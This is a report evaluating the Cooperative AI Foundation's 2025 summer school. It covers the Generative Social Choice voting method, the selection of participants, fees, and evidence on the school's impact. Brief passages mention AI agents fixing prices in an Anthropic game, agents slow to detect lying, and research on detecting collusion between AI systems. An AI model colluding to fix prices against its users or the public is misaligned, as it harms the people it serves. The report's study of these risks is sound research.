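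*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023), which Procaccia co-wrote, uses a language model to write new statements that a given group of people might support. The model also predicts how highly each person would rate a statement, based on what that person has written about the subject. The aim is a short set of statements, each representing an equal share of the participants.

Suppose four people want two statements, so each statement should represent two of them. The invented ratings below run from 0 to 6.

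| | Statement X | Statement Y | Statement Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Ben | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Cara | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Dan | 3 | 0 | 4 |

The method finds the statement that some pair likes best, scoring each pair by the lower of its two ratings. Y wins because Ana and Ben both give it at least 5. The method assigns them to Y and repeats the search with Cara and Dan, which produces Z. It does not select X, the compromise that everybody finds tolerable.

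Fish and colleagues proved that this method never leaves out a large enough group with a shared view. With *n* people and *k* statements, a group is large enough if it has at least *n*/*k* members. A set of statements leaves out such a group if every member would rate the same other statement at or above a certain level and their own assigned statement below it. Choosing X and Y above would leave out Cara and Dan, who both give Z at least 4 and X only 3.

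The proof assumes that the language model does both jobs perfectly, so the researchers also tested it in practice. In August 2024 they asked 100 US residents for their views on abortion. OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted their ratings of sample statements with an average error of 0.93 points on the seven-point scale. GPT-4o was poor at identifying people who could agree with each other, so the researchers used a standard method for grouping similar data for that step.

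The process produced five statements. Three favoured abortion rights, one opposed abortion, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but accepted it in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement to maximise the average rating. Of the 100, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", the top two ratings.

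Giving GPT-4o all the answers and asking it for five statements did nearly as well, scoring 78 out of 100. The more elaborate method had a clearer advantage in protecting groups. The researchers looked for groups whose members would all prefer the same statement from the other method's set. The largest such group had five people when they tested the elaborate method's set and nine when they tested the simple method's. Both were well short of the 20 needed to show that a set had failed, although the check covered only the ten statements in the study.

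Most Americans already have a view on abortion, and a language model's training data includes a great deal about it. A follow-up paper with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), reports that the method also worked for US views on how far chatbots should adapt to their users. Fish and colleagues do not consider the method ready for important decisions, because participants could write answers designed to manipulate the model, and the model may be biased against some groups or opinions. As a safeguard, they suggest also letting people vote on each other's statements, and rejecting the AI's set if one of those statements reveals a neglected group.

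### Fake adverts in Taiwan and votes in Marlow

Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, discussed with Agnew how governments can make policy and build consensus online. Tang had helped build Join, a Taiwanese government website for public participation that led to easier access to tax software and changes to the rules on cancer treatment. The Cooperative AI Foundation highlighted one example from the conversation, in which fake adverts are dealt with without censorship by slowing the connection to the servers that host them.

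Slowing a connection works much like the fine in the two firms' contract. The material stays online, but visitors lose patience and the host loses business. If a fake advert earns the host 10 and the slower connection costs it 15, the host is better off removing the advert. Somebody still has to decide which adverts are fake, and a government could misuse the same power against its critics. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that when a state protects people from harmful content, it gains more control over what they see.

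It therefore matters that the idea came from the public. The Cooperative AI Foundation says that it came from a "representative" online deliberation, but does not say how many people took part, how the organisers chose them or how much fake advertising fell afterwards. Its account illustrates how citizens can contribute a policy idea, but is much weaker evidence that the policy worked.

The Pol.is polls at Marlow were a simpler form of online deliberation, with no language model to draft compromises. The participants' preference for cautious cooperation over too much trust fits Anthropic's later finding that many agents are slow to spot a liar.

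The explicit rules on cooperation that divided the group would be hard to write. A ban on deals between agents that work for rival users would rule out the price-fixing in Anthropic's pricing game, but also the truces that ended the fights over the software.

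## Participants, funded places and the effect on the field

The participants at Marlow came from all over the world, and the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) chose them partly for their variety. In the write-up of the week, CAIF's managing director argued that the field needs more people who know both computer science and game theory. The director said it also needs social scientists, people who apply theory in practical settings, and researchers in complex systems science, which studies how large patterns arise from many interacting parts. CAIF tries to select for this mix each year. Chacon-Chamorro met people from machine learning, game theory, philosophy and the social sciences.

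The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) has not published a breakdown of the 2025 participants by subject, country or career stage. According to its accounts, most participants in 2024 were students who had just started a PhD or hoped to start one soon. The 2025 group in Marlow was probably similar, because CAIF aimed both courses at the same kind of person.

The school recruited largely through existing networks. Shah, who had lectured at the 2024 school, sent the call to researchers in multi-agent systems. A month later Marcus Pivato, an economist in Paris, forwarded it to a mailing list on social choice, the study of how groups make decisions. Much the same text appeared on the EA Forum under the title *Applications open for the Cooperative AI Summer School 2025*. CAIF explicitly invited sociologists, but a sociologist with no contacts in these networks was much less likely to hear about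 the school.

### How CAIF chose participants

Applicants had to be over 18, and CAIF expected to accept people already working in or close to cooperative AI. The Cooperative AI Foundation assessed them on five criteria:

- potential for impact
- motivation and engagement with cooperative AI
- timing and fit with their career stage
- prioritisation of challenges in cooperative AI
- contribution to the summer school group

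CAIF does not explain on the course page how it weighs these criteria. "Prioritisation" presumably means judging which problems in the field matter most. The criterion about the group lets CAIF choose, say, an economist over a slightly stronger computer scientist if it already has plenty of computer scientists.

CAIF has not published the number of applicants, the acceptance rate or the number of funded places for the 2025 summer school. It said only that it had received many more applications than it had places in each of the previous two years. It has published applicant figures for its PhD fellowship, which gives doctoral students money and other support. CAIF chose 16 fellows from 177 applicants for 2025, according to *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2025), although its accounts give 150 applicants.

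### Fees and funded places

Students and independent researchers paid £250, while faculty and other working professionals paid £500. The fee covered a hotel room for four nights, dinner on the first night, and every breakfast and lunch. Participants paid for their own travel, the other three dinners and, if they needed one, a visa costing about £100.

Anyone whose university or employer could not pay the fee could ask CAIF to waive it. They needed a letter of support from an academic supervisor or equivalent, which an independent researcher might have found harder to get. CAIF also offered bursaries towards travel, visas and food for people who could not otherwise have come. It explained how to apply for these only after offering a place, so people who needed a bursary had to apply to the school without knowing how much help they would receive.

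A rough estimate based on the 2024 accounts is that over 40% of the participants in Santa Cruz paid nothing. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) took in £7,038 from events that year, or about $9,000. The lowest fee was $350, so at most about 26 of the 46 participants can have paid, and at least 20 or so had free places. If some paid the higher fee of $700, even more places were free. The estimate assumes that CAIF counted all the fees as event income for 2024. A similar share of free places at Marlow is plausible, because CAIF offered waivers on the same terms, but it has published nothing that would confirm this.

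Even participants who paid received a large subsidy. CAIF's 2024 spending on events, excluding staff time, averages about £3,000 per person across the 46 people at the school and the 38 at the senior retreat. The school's own figure may be lower, because the retreat may have cost more per head and some of the money may have gone on other events.

The cost of the Marlow school is unknown. In May 2026 the latest accounts listed by Open Charities were for 2024, and CAIF's accounts combine all its events in one figure anyway. If Marlow also cost £3,000 per person, the total for 65 people was nearly £200,000. If all 65 had paid the student fee, that would have raised £16,250.

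### What changed from 2024

The table compares the two schools, using the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Summer School 2024* page for most of the earlier details.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Santa Cruz, California | Marlow, England |
| Dates | 19–23 June | 9–13 July |
| Attendees | 46 | over 65 |
| Fee for students / professionals | $350 / $700 | £250 / £500 |
| Listed speakers | 7 | 11, none of them from 2024 |
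| Application deadline | 26 April | 7 March |
| Latest date for decisions | 10 May | 10 April |
| Time from decision to start | 40 days | 90 days |
| Help with travel costs | by contacting CAIF | stated bursaries |
| Career sessions | none mentioned | career development workshops |

The school grew by at least 40%, but the student fee hardly changed, since $350 was worth about £275 in June 2024. The extra 50 days between decision and start probably mattered most to people who needed a visa. Forty days is very little time to get an American visa, and CAIF said in 2025 that it was sending decisions three months ahead to allow for visa applications. Stating the bursaries openly should have helped the same people, because some applicants will not ask for money they don't know is available. CAIF has not published where participants came from in either year, so outsiders cannot check whether these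 changes brought in a wider group.

The speakers' backgrounds also changed. All seven in 2024 came from universities or AI companies, and three worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. In 2025 only Larson worked at either company, and the list included people from government, a nonprofit and a public research agency. This fits the greater attention at Marlow to democracy and the effects of AI on society. CAIF puts the lectures online, so inviting new speakers each year also gives people who cannot attend a wider range of lectures to watch.

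CAIF edited its 2024 page after the event, so the page can't show whether the selection criteria changed for 2025. It now lists the same five criteria as the 2025 page, in the same words.

### The school as a way into the field

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) argues that the school offers a "pathway" into cooperative AI. The field has many open questions and few people trained to work on them. A short course can teach able students the basic theory, show them which questions are open and introduce them to possible collaborators. Some will then choose research topics in the field, and CAIF can support them with fellowships and grants. Around 50 people attended the first school in 2023, and CAIF's stated aim for it was to increase the number of researchers in the field.

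According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, its research director, Lewis Hammond, gave career advice at Marlow on how to do research that makes a difference, which mistakes to avoid, and which neglected areas might offer opportunities to people choosing their academic path.

The usual argument for working in neglected areas is that returns diminish. An eleventh person joining ten others on a problem adds 10% to the effort and may well find something important that nobody has looked for. Someone joining a thousand others adds only 0.1%, and somebody else would probably have made the same discoveries soon afterwards.

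Hammond spoke on a similar theme at the next school, in Toronto, and CAIF summarised that talk more fully. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* (2026), Hammond said researchers should consider how future AI capabilities could change the importance of a problem, whether somebody could misuse their results, and whether the work could backfire. Hammond recommended research on testing groups of agents, detecting and preventing collusion between AI systems, and "agentic inequality", roughly the advantage that people with better AI agents could gain over everyone else.

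A topic may also be neglected for good reasons, for example because nobody knows how to make progress on it. People who use the argument therefore usually consider importance and tractability too, meaning how readily extra work produces results. A doctoral student who chooses a neglected topic may struggle to find a supervisor who knows the subject or a job afterwards. CAIF's fellowships and grants reduce the risk for students who follow Hammond's advice, but they also give CAIF a lot of influence over which neglected topics people choose.

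### Evidence on motivation and careers

The only relevant survey result comes from the 2024 school. In that survey, 74% of attendees said the school had increased their motivation to pursue careers in cooperative AI (Tilli, 2025, *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*).

Neither Tilli's post nor the accounts give the number of people who answered. The 74% would be 34 people if all 46 answered, but 26 people, or 57% of the group, if only 35 did.

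The lack of a comparison group is the larger problem. Most participants were about to start or had just started a PhD in a related topic, and many people at that stage become more committed to their subject without attending a summer school. Participants were also reporting on themselves to an organisation that had paid most of the cost of their week.

CAIF had probably also selected participants for their motivation, which could bias the result in either direction. Motivated people may be quick to say that a course made them more motivated. But someone who had already settled on a career in cooperative AI had little room to report an increase, and could be among the 26% who did not.

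CAIF could get better evidence of the school's effect by using its own records to identify applicants who narrowly got or narrowly missed a place, then asking them two or three years later what they are working on. It turns away many applicants, and the two groups are probably much alike, so the difference between them would be a fair estimate of what the school added. Because the groups would be small, only a large effect would be detectable.

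Tilli responds to such doubts by saying that CAIF's work typically takes years to have a measurable impact, so early reports have to concentrate on activities and the reasons for expecting them to help. This is reasonable for the 2025 school, since a student who began a PhD that autumn would not normally have finished by the end of 2026. It is less convincing for the 2023 school, whose participants have had more than three years to publish, apply for grants or leave the field. In the 2024 accounts, the trustees said that the first impact report would begin a more systematic yearly record of results. As of 9 September 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's blog listed no second impact report and no survey of the Marlow participants.

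Another test of the case is whether participants later joined CAIF's other programmes. The first fellowships CAIF announced after Marlow went to 14 of 240 applicants (Cooperative AI Foundation, *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, 2026). None of the 14 mentions a summer school in the biographies CAIF published. This is weak evidence against the school, because few people would put a five-day course in a one-paragraph biography, and CAIF has not published a list of Marlow participants to compare with the fellows.

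Movement from the CAIF fellowship to the summer school is easier to document than the reverse. Claude Formanek and Nathaniel Sauerberg became CAIF fellows in January 2025, and Akash Agrawal and Matīss Apinis followed in February 2026. All four won prizes at the Toronto school in August 2026. CAIF gives its fellows invitations and travel money for relevant events, so their attendance was to be expected.

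Joseph Low and Oscar Duys, who also presented posters in Toronto, had just completed a three-month research fellowship in Cape Town that CAIF helped to fund. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports that the organisers accepted about one applicant in a hundred.

Counting the school participants with CAIF fellowships would therefore credit the school with people who were already in the field. Counting joint papers has the same problem. Agrawal's CV lists *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, a 2025 paper written with Hammond, CAIF's research director, but that paper came before the Toronto school and so was not a result of it.

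Students also enter the field through their supervisors. Five of the 16 fellows named in January 2025 were doctoral students of people who lectured at Marlow that July: two of Conitzer's, two of Schroeder de Witt's and one of Vinitsky's. Students with such supervisors would probably have entered cooperative AI without a summer school. The school could make more difference to people at universities where nobody works on the subject, which is a good argument for the bursaries.

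CAIF also pays for longer training. It spent $34,147 to sponsor two researchers at MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, according to the foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers*. One of them, Zora Che, was also among the first PhD fellows.

A MATS place cost CAIF about $17,000, four or five times as much as the average place at its 2024 school and retreat. If the aim is to produce researchers, a MATS place would have to be four or five times as likely to produce one to be equally good value. That is quite possible, since MATS scholars carry out a research project with a mentor, but CAIF has not published the figures needed to check.

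Chacon-Chamorro's blog post suggests a benefit that a count of new researchers would not include. At Marlow, Chacon-Chamorro presented a poster on "cooperative resilience", or how well a group of agents keeps working together under disruption. The research already had four planned stages, and Chacon-Chamorro had written a paper on the first two, defining resilience and measuring it. The other two were to find out what makes agents behave resiliently and to design agents that do.

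The school therefore did not bring Chacon-Chamorro into the field. The post describes meeting people with closely related questions and returning with new perspectives and collaborations for the rest of the doctorate. It is one person's account, written within days by somebody who had enjoyed the week, and it does not name the collaborations or show what came of them. But five days in a hotel with 65 people who share an unusual interest could plausibly help someone find colleagues, perhaps more plausibly than it could change their career.

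### The 2026 redesign

In 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) redesigned the school for people who, like Chacon-Chamorro, already had work of their own. Its *Summer School 2026* page describes an "advanced programme" for early-career professionals already working in or studying cooperative AI. Applicants first had to submit one piece of written work from the previous two years on cooperative AI or a closely related subject. CAIF then invited some of them to make a full application and offered places directly to a few exceptional applicants.

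For the written work, CAIF accepted blog posts, course essays and research proposals as well as published papers, but rejected anything that seemed mainly AI-generated. It advised people with nothing to send to start with its online course, and those who had done well could ask for an invitation to apply. The fees rose slightly, to £275 and £550, and CAIF kept the waivers and bursaries.

The 2026 school took place at Victoria College in Toronto from 3 to 7 August, with 45 participants, about 20 fewer than at Marlow. Participants spent the second half of the week on team projects, whereas Chacon-Chamorro's team at Marlow had a single session. Tilli, who had by then moved to the organisation Allelo, led a workshop on working out step by step how a project would lead to its intended result. Hammond taught a session on research methods, and the teams looked for weaknesses in their own proposals.

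The Cooperative AI Foundation gave the prize for best project to Apinis, Sauerberg, Agrawal and Alessandro Veneri. They studied bargaining between two agents who each lack some information about the situation, and asked whether changing what the agents know could produce a "safe Pareto improvement". This is a change that leaves no agent worse off than it would have been, even if nobody can predict how the agents would have bargained. At least three of the four winners were already fellows of the foundation, which suggests the new format suited people with experience.

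CAIF says it added the extra stage of selection because of its limited capacity and the level of the projects. It does not say whether anything it learned at Marlow led to the change. The new rules probably make the school more useful to those who get in, because participants can start serious work on the first day. The rules also make it harder for economists and sociologists who are new to the subject to get a place. They could apply to Marlow with a demonstrated interest and good work in their own discipline. Most would now have to take the online course first, which doesn't have the meals and office hours where Marlow participants could meet researchers in person.
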